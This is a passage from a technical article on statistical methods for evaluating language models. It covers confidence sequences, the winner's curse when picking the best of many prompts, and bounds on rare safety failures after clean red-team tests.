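P(k passes in n runs, given θ) > 0.05 / (n + 1).

The sequence fails only if the e-value against the true θ ever reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%.

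For 27 passes in 30 runs, the right side is 0.05/31 = 0.0016. The binomial probability of 27 passes equals this value at θ = 65.1% and θ = 99.2%, which are the ends of the interval. The next table compares the sequence with the Wilson interval, in percent.

| Result | Wilson, one planned look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 74.4 to 96.5 | 65.1 to 99.2 |
| 30 of 30 | 88.6 to 100 | 80.7 to 100 |
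| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0 to 91.7 | 86.2 to 93.1 |

With a score of 90%, the confidence sequence needs about 80 runs to become as narrow as the Wilson interval is after 30. The extra runs are needed because the evaluator may stop at any moment, and some of them are saved only if testing often ends early. After four straight passes, when the Bayesian evaluator stopped, the sequence still runs from 32% to 100%. It excludes 50% only after eight straight passes.

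The uniform distribution over θ looks like a prior, but a bad choice here makes the interval wider while coverage stays at least 95% at every pass rate. With the Beta(3, 7) prior, the credible interval after 27 passes in 30 excluded the observed rate of 90%. If the same distribution determines how the gamblers' dollar is split, the confidence sequence after 30 runs is 51.6% to 99.9%, which includes 90%.

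The guarantee depends on the binomial model, so it doesn't hold if an evaluator counts ten variants of one scenario as ten separate runs. The evaluator could instead bet once per scenario, on the average score across its variants.

### CELEUS and the cost of a five-point interval

*CELEUS* combines e-values with choosing informative questions. A small language model predicts how the tested model will do on every question in a large pool. The software picks questions more often when the estimated chance of a wrong prediction is high, then corrects for the selection probabilities. It runs a betting process against each possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the process's wealth is below the limit. Testing stops when the interval containing these rates is at most five percentage points wide.

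In a simulation designed to expose the problem with early stopping, intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for intervals from CELEUS. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval, but its published guarantee assumes fixed groups.

The next table gives the median number of questions each method needed on three real datasets. The standard method bets on uniformly chosen questions without predictions. The simplified version of CELEUS also chooses questions uniformly and makes no predictions, but it never repeats a question and keeps the rest of the procedure.

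| Dataset | Pool | Standard betting | Simplified CELEUS | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer questions than standard betting, but the simplified version alone achieved 62% to 82% of that reduction. Predictions and question selection contributed the rest.

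These are also large samples for a five-point interval. If the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance, the normal approximation requires at most about 1,540 random questions for that width, whatever the pass rate. Even Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees coverage at any sample size, requires only 2,951, fewer than CELEUS used on any of the three datasets. An evaluator who knows from the start that they want a five-point interval may therefore be better off with a fixed sample. The case for a confidence sequence is stronger when the evaluator wants to stop for another reason, such as when the pass rate is clearly below a safety limit.

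CELEUS estimates the error rate over a wider population, so it adds a margin in case the pool is unrepresentative. With 68,221 questions, this margin is 0.6 points on each side. With 500 questions it would be 6.6 points, so the interval would be wider than five points even if the evaluator ran the whole pool. A five-point interval requires a pool of at least 3,500 questions, which rules out most benchmarks of expert-written tasks.

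### When uniform sampling is hard to beat

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, preliminary version) uses the predictions from Factorized Active Querying to build confidence sequences that allow testing to stop at any time. It compares several ways of choosing questions from a bank of 500, using simulated models that resembled earlier models to varying degrees.

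No selection rule was best in every case. Uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules and, combined with a simple betting method, was competitive in all five settings. These results come from only eight simulated sets of answers per setting, with two runs on each. The researchers checked candidate pass rates on a grid, a shortcut that they warn does not in general give a valid confidence sequence.

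Uniform sampling should do well because it allows larger bets. Answers to rarely selected questions get large weights, so a gambler who bet heavily could lose everything on one of them. Bets must therefore be small enough to survive the worst possible answer. If every question is equally likely to be selected, Hsu and Shekhar's formula allows a bet of up to 0.67 against a candidate pass rate of 50%. If some questions have only a twentieth of that probability, the limit falls to 0.05. With small bets, the gambler's wealth grows slowly, even if the selected questions are more informative. Hait similarly concludes that, when an estimate combines several categories of task, very uneven selection can widen the confidence sequence even though it reduces the variance.

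Inaccurate predictions also delay stopping. In the study, both kinds of confidence sequence shrank more slowly when the new model was unlike the earlier ones. The simple betting method was less affected, because wrong predictions make its estimate noisier but don't bias it. The other method bets on the predictions, so it makes losing bets when they are wrong.

### A leaderboard that people can check at any time

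People look at leaderboards constantly, and each look at a ranking of many models involves several comparisons that could be wrong. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times over 2,000 questions. They used Holm's method to correct for the number of pairs but did not correct for the number of looks. At least one false claim appeared in 30% of the simulations with exact McNemar tests and in 51% with normal-approximation tests. With a single planned look, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

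The replacement method gives each ordered pair of models a gambler who bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. For every ranking, it averages the wealth of all the gamblers who should not be able to profit if that ranking is true. It eliminates the ranking if the average reaches 20, and reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common. Averaging works even though the models answer the same questions, because an average of e-values is an e-value however they are correlated. In the simulation with six equal models, the error rate was 1.6%.

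Khosravi and Huo then replayed the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the questions in random order. The method could stop testing a model once it had established whether the model was in the top three on MMLU. Doing this for all 395 models took 6.2% of the full evaluation, equivalent to running about 24 models on every question. Most models were far from the top three, so their status was clear early.

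Models with similar scores take much longer to rank. Among the twenty best models, the method had established the order of half the pairs by the midpoint of MMLU, but only 17% on TruthfulQA and none on the ARC science questions. Ordinary methods can establish the order of more pairs at an early planned look. The guarantee requires a fixed list of models and a random order of questions, so it doesn't yet cover a leaderboard that adds new models every week.

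If models' answers vary between runs, even a complete pass through the benchmark may rank the models in the wrong order. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times each on GSM8K. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, and every reversal was among three closely matched models. Their method checks the evidence after each complete run. After two runs, it had established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models. It leaves pairs unranked until there is enough evidence, so readers can see which gaps might still be due to chance.

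## Reporting the best of many configurations

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator stop at any time, but it assumes that the evaluator chose the prompt and settings in advance. Evaluators often try many prompts or agent setups and report the best score. That score is usually too high because the top configuration probably benefited from luck on the test, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

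### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and the model has a 50% chance of passing every item with every prompt. The standard error of each score is 7.1 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt has an expected score of

50% + 1.87 × 7.1 points = 63%.

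If some items are easier than others, the prompts' chance errors are correlated, and picking the best score inflates it less. With a correlation of 0.5 between two prompts' results on the same item, the expected best score is 59%.

Suppose the winning prompt passes 32 of 50 items. Its Wilson interval runs from 50.1% to 75.9%, which excludes the true pass rate. If results are independent, at least one of the 20 prompts passes 32 or more items in 48% of such searches, so the winner's nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 52% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts restores coverage by widening the interval to 43%–81%, but the interval's centre is still too high.

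A uniform prior on each prompt's pass rate doesn't help. The winner's posterior is Beta(33, 19). Its 95% interval is nearly the same as Wilson's, and it gives a 97.6% probability that the true rate is above 50%. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) uses separate Beta posteriors like this one to choose a system prompt. Each answer updates only the posterior for the prompt that produced it, and the method selects the prompt with the highest posterior mean. It then evaluates that prompt on a validation set, which is a sensible precaution if the validation questions are new.

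Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for configurations that really differ. Let E be the variance of the noise in one score, leaving out luck that all configurations share, and let S be the variance of the true pass rates. If both are normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds its true pass rate by an average of

κ × E / √(E + S),

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are configurations. It is 1.03 for 4 configurations, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. For the 20 equal prompts, S is zero and the formula gives 13 points. If the true pass rates also had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the overstatement would fall to 9.3 points. The search would also be worth doing, since the winner's true pass rate would be on average 9.3 points above that of a typical prompt.

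### What a hierarchical model does with the winner

Suppose the 20 prompts pass 32, 30, 29, 28, 28, 27, 27, 26, 26, 25, 25, 24, 24, 23, 23, 22, 22, 21, 20 and 18 items. Their scores average 50%, with a variance of 49.7 squared percentage points. Noise alone should produce a variance of about 50.1, so partial pooling treats the whole spread as noise and lowers the estimated pass rate of the best prompt from 64% to 50%.

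A full Bayesian analysis allows for small differences between the prompts. With a flat prior on the standard deviation between prompts, the winner's estimated pass rate is about 52%, with a posterior standard deviation of about 4 points. The model needs no special term for the fact that this prompt scored highest, because the other 19 scores show how little the prompts vary, and that corrects the winner's estimate.

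### Whether Bayesians need to correct for selection

In 1994, the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a posterior takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose a quantity in advance or after seeing the results. Frequentists need a correction, because selection changes how often a procedure errs. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the Bayesian claim with a simulation. Each run had ten treatments, whose true effects were drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and measured with noise of variance 4. In 500 runs Senn recorded a random treatment, and in another 500 the one with the highest measurement. The selected treatments had higher measurements, but the same measurement implied the same true effect on average in both groups. For each one-unit increase in the measurement, the true effect rose by an average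 of 0.19 in the random group and 0.20 in the selected group.

The claim depends on the prior being right. If the prompts' true pass rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, prompts with 32 passes would have an average true rate of 63.5%, even when they had the highest score. But the best of 20 such prompts would typically pass about 48 items, and the chance that none passed more than 32 would be about 1 in 6,000. The scores therefore contradict the uniform prior. An analysis with separate priors can't use this information, because each prompt's posterior depends only on that prompt's own results.

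Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, explains that a fixed prior is like having already seen the true effects of thousands of treatments, so measuring nine more adds nothing. But a Bayesian must allow for the selection when all the samples come from the same treatment, as when someone splits 200 measurements of it into ten groups and reports only the highest average. Testing twenty prompts that make no difference to the model is similar, because the evaluator has in effect run one system 1,000 times and seen 500 passes.

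With a hierarchical prior, the estimate for the best treatment also uses the other results, but it then depends on how much the prior allows related treatments to differ. In one of Senn's examples, the best treatment has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1 and the noise variance is 0.5. With independent priors, the best treatment's posterior mean is 2. With 100 treatments and a prior under which they all have the same effect, the formula in Senn's earlier article gives 1.0. It gives 2.0 if half of the prior variance is between related treatments, and 2.2 if 90% is. An evaluator with 20 prompts can estimate this share from the scores, but with three or four prompts the estimate depends largely on the prior. In a comment on Senn's later article, Dawid warned that choosing which quantity to estimate after seeing the data can make the posterior far more sensitive to the prior.

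### Three quantities behind a best score

Suppose now that 19 of the 20 prompts have a true pass rate of 50% and one has 70%. With 50 items, the better prompt wins about 82% of the time. A reported "best score" could then refer to any of these quantities:

- The winner's score on the items used to choose it averages about 71%.
- The winner's pass rate on fresh items is 70% if the better prompt won and 50% if another did.
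- The expected fresh pass rate of the whole search procedure is about 66%, the average over everything the search might return.

A safety evaluator looking for the most a model can do needs the best-scoring configuration's pass rate on fresh items. If one configuration really passes 70% of dangerous tasks, the model has at least that much ability, even if most searches would have missed that configuration. An untested prompt might do better. The average over the search procedure is useful for other purposes, such as predicting what a person with a fixed budget would typically achieve.

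The uncorrected score rises with the number of configurations tried, so a model can appear more dangerous than its predecessor just because the evaluator tried more of them. This is a problem even in a safety evaluation, where a score that errs on the high side may seem cautious.

### How SIREN works

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a method for reporting results after an automated search for good prompts or programs. It works as follows:

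1. The search runs on its own set of items and produces a shortlist of configurations. The evaluator freezes this list.
2. The evaluator runs every configuration on a separate pool of items and splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. The scores on the first half determine a weight for each configuration, proportional to e^(score/τ). A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the best configuration, while a large one spreads it out.
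4. The estimate for this split is the weighted average of the configurations' held-out scores.
5. The evaluator repeats the split ten times and averages the estimates.

A bootstrap then gives the interval. Each item affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half, and indirectly, through the weights, when it is in the scoring half. The method calculates both effects for each item, multiplies their sum by a random number from a standard normal distribution, and adds the results across items. Repeating this 2,000 times, without rerunning the search, shows how much the estimate would vary with a new pool of items.

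The weights have to change smoothly for this calculation to work. If the method picked only the top configuration, a tiny change in the scores could change which one it picked, and the bootstrap would not account for that variation. In simulations with two configurations of similar quality, 95% intervals based on picking the top one had coverage as low as 89.8%. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

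### What the SIREN experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues simulated searches among equally good configurations on 500 items. As the number of configurations rose from 1 to 50, the coverage of a Wald interval for the top-scoring configuration fell from 95.7% to 49.3%. At 50 configurations, every Wald interval that missed the true value lay above it, while SIREN's coverage was 94.4%.

They also simulated two equally good systems, one with three configurations and the other with up to 50. When both had three, each had the higher best score about half the time. When the second had 50, its best score was higher 94% of the time. SIREN's intervals for the two systems always overlapped, so it never ranked one above the other, although requiring intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than comparing two scores.

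The experiments with real models covered 176 cases, combining 11 open models, two MMLU-Pro subjects (mathematics and law), two search methods and four search budgets. Zhang and colleagues compared each reported score with a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule. The highest score on the shortlist exceeded the reference by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 167 of the 176 cases, SIREN correctly showed whether the tuned system beat the default prompt, compared with 109 for the highest score.

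Much of that gap comes from averaging over the shortlist and has little to do with luck. In these experiments τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a configuration that scored 10 percentage points higher than another got only 1.1 times its weight, and the reference was close to a plain average. The best configuration for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 32.4% on mathematics. Picking the top configuration on one half of the items and testing it on the other half gave 32.3% on average over ten splits, so the score was not inflated much. SIREN reported 21.3%, which would badly mislead an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do.

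An appendix compares each method's estimate with the value of its own rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 cases. This comparison treats the observed table of scores as the whole population, so it ignores any luck the winner had with those particular items. But it shows that most of the original gap arose because the two methods estimate different quantities.

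SIREN's guarantee also holds only for a fixed shortlist and a large pool of items, so it doesn't cover how the shortlist would change if the search ran again. Zhang and colleagues reran one search ten times on the law questions. The configurations it returned averaged 35.2% on fresh items, compared with 34.7% for SIREN's weighted rule in the original run. The 95% interval for this difference ran from 3.0 points in one direction to 1.9 in the other, which is too wide to show that the two quantities are practically equal.

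### When many developers use one test set

A public benchmark can produce a winner's curse even if each developer tries only one configuration, because readers pay most attention to the top score. The problem gets worse when developers use earlier scores to design their next attempt. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 two-option questions, and a developer submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54%. If the developer then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the combined answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

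In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout to limit this kind of leak. A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the hidden score with random noise added, and each noisy answer uses part of a fixed budget. The developer therefore learns little about the hidden items unless the model has overfitted.

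In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested how much years of reuse had inflated scores on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. They collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. The size of the old test set probably limited the effect of reuse. With 50,000 images, even the best of 10,000 equally good models would gain less than one percentage point from luck. On the 41 non-public problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best of only ten such models could gain up to 12 points.

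*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

Automated systems can now repeat this process without a human developer. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of items. In experiments planned in advance, the final score on the fixed set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. For a newer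 model that started from a good instruction, the reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

### Choosing a remedy when items are scarce

Fresh items, sample splitting and shrinkage all reduce the winner's curse, but they have different drawbacks. The table compares them for the search with one prompt at 70% and 19 at 50%.

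| Method | Items needed | Chance of finding the better prompt | Estimate if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on 50 items, test on 50 fresh ones | 100 | 82% | 70% on average, standard error 6.5 points |
| Choose on 25 items, test on the other 25 | 50 | 57% | 70% on average, standard error 9.2 points |
| Choose on 50 items, then shrink | 50 | 82% | about 56% after a score of 70% |

Testing on fresh items is the best option if the evaluator can get them. It adds only 50 runs to the search's 1,000, since only the winner must be retested. Splitting requires no new items, but it makes the search less likely to find the better prompt and gives a less precise estimate. Repeating the split many times reduces the noise, but different splits can produce different winners, so the average describes the search procedure instead of one configuration.

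Shrinkage uses every item for the search, but it pulls the estimated score of the one effective prompt towards those of the 19 ordinary ones, just as partial pooling pulled down the estimated score of the unusual group of dangerous tasks.

Hu and Tang's results also support testing on fresh items. With 16 items, shrinking each gain by a factor estimated from the scores removed most of the average overstatement, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Testing the first and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 runs, a tenth as many as the search used.

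Two stricter rules for accepting a new instruction did not improve final held-out accuracy over keeping the version with the best score. One rule chose a version on half of the items and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. The other used a Bayesian threshold with a prior from pilot runs, and it did significantly worse on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

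An evaluator who is looking for dangerous capabilities and has very few items should use most of them to search for the best configuration, then write a small new set to test that configuration. Testing on new items works even if nobody recorded how many configurations were tried, whereas shrinkage requires the scores of all the configurations and a Bonferroni correction requires at least the number tried.

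## Showing that failures are rare

When a developer tests a model for dangerous behaviour, the best outcome is usually no failures. But a model that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would still get through 300 tests without a failure 74% of the time, so the evaluator needs to know how high the true failure rate could be when the observed rate is 0%.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is f and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − f)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

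f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is approximately −f, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. For 520 clean tests, the exact limit is 0.574% and the rule of three gives 0.577%. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit, 0.71%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

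A Bayesian upper limit is the failure rate that has 95% of the posterior probability below it. The table shows this limit for three priors on the failure rate.

| Prior | Upper limit before testing | Upper limit after 520 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.573% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99.4% | 0.369% |
| Concentrated near zero, Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.0300% | 0.0285% |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same limit as the frequentist formula. The concentrated prior gives a limit 20 times lower, but almost all of that reduction comes from the prior rather than the 520 real tests. This prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 9,999 hypothetical clean tests.

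The prior matters so much because a clean result is about equally probable at all very low failure rates. The chance of 520 clean tests is 95% if the model fails once in 10,000 runs and 99.95% if it fails once in a million, so a clean result barely changes the prior odds between these two rates. With no failures, the uniform prior gives a limit 55% higher than the Jeffreys prior does. If the model had failed 5 of the 520 tests, the likelihood would have peaked near 1%, and the uniform and Jeffreys limits would have been 2.0% and 1.9%.

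The difference between the priors grows when the evaluator predicts a large deployment. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m runs are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) with a uniform prior. After 520 clean tests, the probability that the next 520 are also clean is 50% with the uniform prior and 71% with the Jeffreys prior. For the next million runs, the probabilities are 0.05% and 2.3%, which differ by a factor of 44 even though both priors count as vague.

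### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars also have to judge software that has never failed in testing. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for such cases. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

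Suppose an assessor with this belief wants to claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the software has passed 520 tests. The worst prior puts its 90% at exactly 0.01%, the highest rate the belief allows, and the remaining 10% just above 0.1%. The posterior probability of the claim is then

0.9 × 0.9999^520 / (0.9 × 0.9999^520 + 0.1 × 0.999^520) = 93.5%.

Putting the 10% at a much higher failure rate would be less cautious, although it sounds more pessimistic. If it were at 1%, the clean tests would almost rule out that rate, and the posterior probability of the claim would be 99.9%. The posterior probability is lowest when the 10% is at a failure rate just high enough to make the claim false, because the tests would probably have found no failures at that rate.

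The assessor would need 830 tests with no failures to be 95% sure of the claim. The frequentist formula, which uses no prior belief, requires 2,995. But an assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 3,270.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for a different claim, that the software will handle its next m tasks without a failure. With the same belief and 520 clean tests, the probability of another 520 clean runs is at least 92.4%. The worst prior for this claim puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of 0.148%. At that rate, the software would have a 46% chance of passing all 520 tests, and then a 54% chance of failing at least once in the next 520 runs.

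The worst prior therefore depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that this kind of caution is relative, so an assessor can't use one conservative prior for every question. Stating more beliefs brings the result closer to that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. If the assessor states no beliefs, the worst prior puts all its weight near a failure rate of 100%, and no number of clean tests can change that.

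Conservative methods can also require much more testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares how far a self-driving car would have to drive, under different statistical methods, to support a claim about its fatality rate. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as a classical test or a Bayesian analysis with a uniform or Jeffreys prior, and even the shorter distances were prohibitive.

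The starting belief has to come from evidence other than the tests. For conventional software, that evidence could be an analysis of the code or a record of failure-free use elsewhere. Developers can't yet check a language model's internal workings the way they can check code, so a 90% belief that its failure rate is below 0.01% would be hard to justify.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which safety claims a clean result can support. The table gives the number of independent clean tests needed for two kinds of claim.

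| Claim | Failure rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude this rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold from this rate to half of it | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

Kaur works at a security firm, but the binomial formula reproduces all of these numbers. The second row matters to a developer who says that a new model fails half as often as the last one. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio after 520 clean tests is

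(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the tests would still give the higher one a probability of 44% afterwards. If one of the 520 tests had failed, that probability would have been 61%.

Kaur also argues that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common enough. With 520 tests, this happens when the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. The comparison can mislead because, above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of 520 tests, so a single failure suggests a rate below 1%.

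Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites. The next table covers five of them.

| Suite | Items | Upper limit after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 items needed to exclude a 1% failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect the difference, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 items per model.

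The audit uses only each suite's size and assumed failure rates, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 items measure whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would provide little evidence about how often a model gives harmful answers.

### What correlated prompts do to the limit

All these numbers assume independent tests, but many safety prompts are variants of a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. The design effect is then 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 gives 274, and using 274 in the formula gives an upper limit of 1.09%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, like the one used earlier for the 20 scenarios. That model gives a limit of 0.82%. If all ten variants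 in each family always gave the same result, the evaluator would effectively have only 52 tests, and the limit would be 5.6%.

A result with no failures provides no information about which correlation is right, because every family scores zero. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as earlier models that failed some of the prompts.

Published reports rarely contain enough detail for this correction. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with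 exact numbers of both failures and tests, and none with information about correlation.

A test gives more evidence if it would probably expose a dangerous model. Suppose a team of expert testers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. On an ordinary benchmark, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds that its failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor.

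These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To estimate the 90%, an evaluator would have to try the procedure on a model known to be dangerous. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts the team tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also measure a rare failure by sampling from a distribution that makes it common, then correcting for the change. This is importance sampling, and the distribution used for sampling is the proposal. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x under normal conditions, q(x) is its probability under the proposal, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from k samples is

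(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

The weights p(x)/q(x) correct for unequal sampling, as the inverse-probability weights do in adaptive testing. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives every possible failure a nonzero probability.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 runs, and the proposal raises the failure rate to one in ten without changing the relative frequency of different failures. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples, the evaluator would see about 50 failures and estimate the original rate as 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.01%, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 runs for the same precision.

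The result depends heavily on the proposal. Suppose instead that half of the 0.01% comes from a second kind of failure, which the proposal produces only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of evaluations, it would not appear in any of the 500 samples. The evaluator would then report about 0.005%, half the true rate, with a small standard error and no sign of a problem. In the remaining evaluations, a single failure of this kind would have a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 1%, which is 100 times too high. These rare overestimates make the average over all evaluations correct, even though almost every estimate is too low.

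*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used modified copies of language models as proposal distributions for importance sampling. The researchers tested five open models on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT and compared their estimates with those from ordinary sampling with 10,000 responses per prompt. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

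The comparison left out prompts for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, so it can't confirm the method's lowest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator usually can't apply it to a commercial model.

The researchers also counted how many prompts produced at least one harmful response. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% with one response per prompt to 74% with 10,000. Some of this increase could be grader error. An AI grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe responses.

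Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, changed the distribution of questions instead of the model. They turned school mathematics problems into nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions, and counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers was wrong. Failures were highly concentrated. For one model and template, 86% had the same value for one number in the question.

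The researchers looked for such values by starting with uniform sampling and repeatedly shifting probability towards values that appeared in failures. They then mixed in some uniform sampling, as Factorized Active Querying does, to limit the largest weight. This prevents extreme estimates, but a small sample may still miss some kinds of failure.

To get an equally narrow interval, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but in the worst case it needed about as many. The gain was largest with a vote over 16 answers and almost disappeared with a vote over four answers on the same template, probably because random errors were spread over many questions. The researchers chose the best sampling settings after checking which ones gave intervals with coverage close to 99%. An evaluator with a new model couldn't make that check because they wouldn't know the true failure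 rate, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

Such precision can help distinguish models with similar accuracy. On one template in the study, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 0.061% of the time and the other 0.025%. Some other combinations of model and template had no failures in a million samples, and the study reports an upper limit of 0.00053% on their failure rates. But those samples reused a stored set of answers, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh runs.

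In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object that sampling estimates like those of Angell and colleagues come without a guarantee. They instead search for harmful responses to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The sum is a lower limit on the true failure probability, even if the search misses most harmful responses, so it can prove that failures are too common but not that they are rare.

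### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a larger set of prompts.

For each prompt with failure probability p, the researchers calculate the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

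For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a failure probability p of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1%. When the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a failure probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each might well find no failures.

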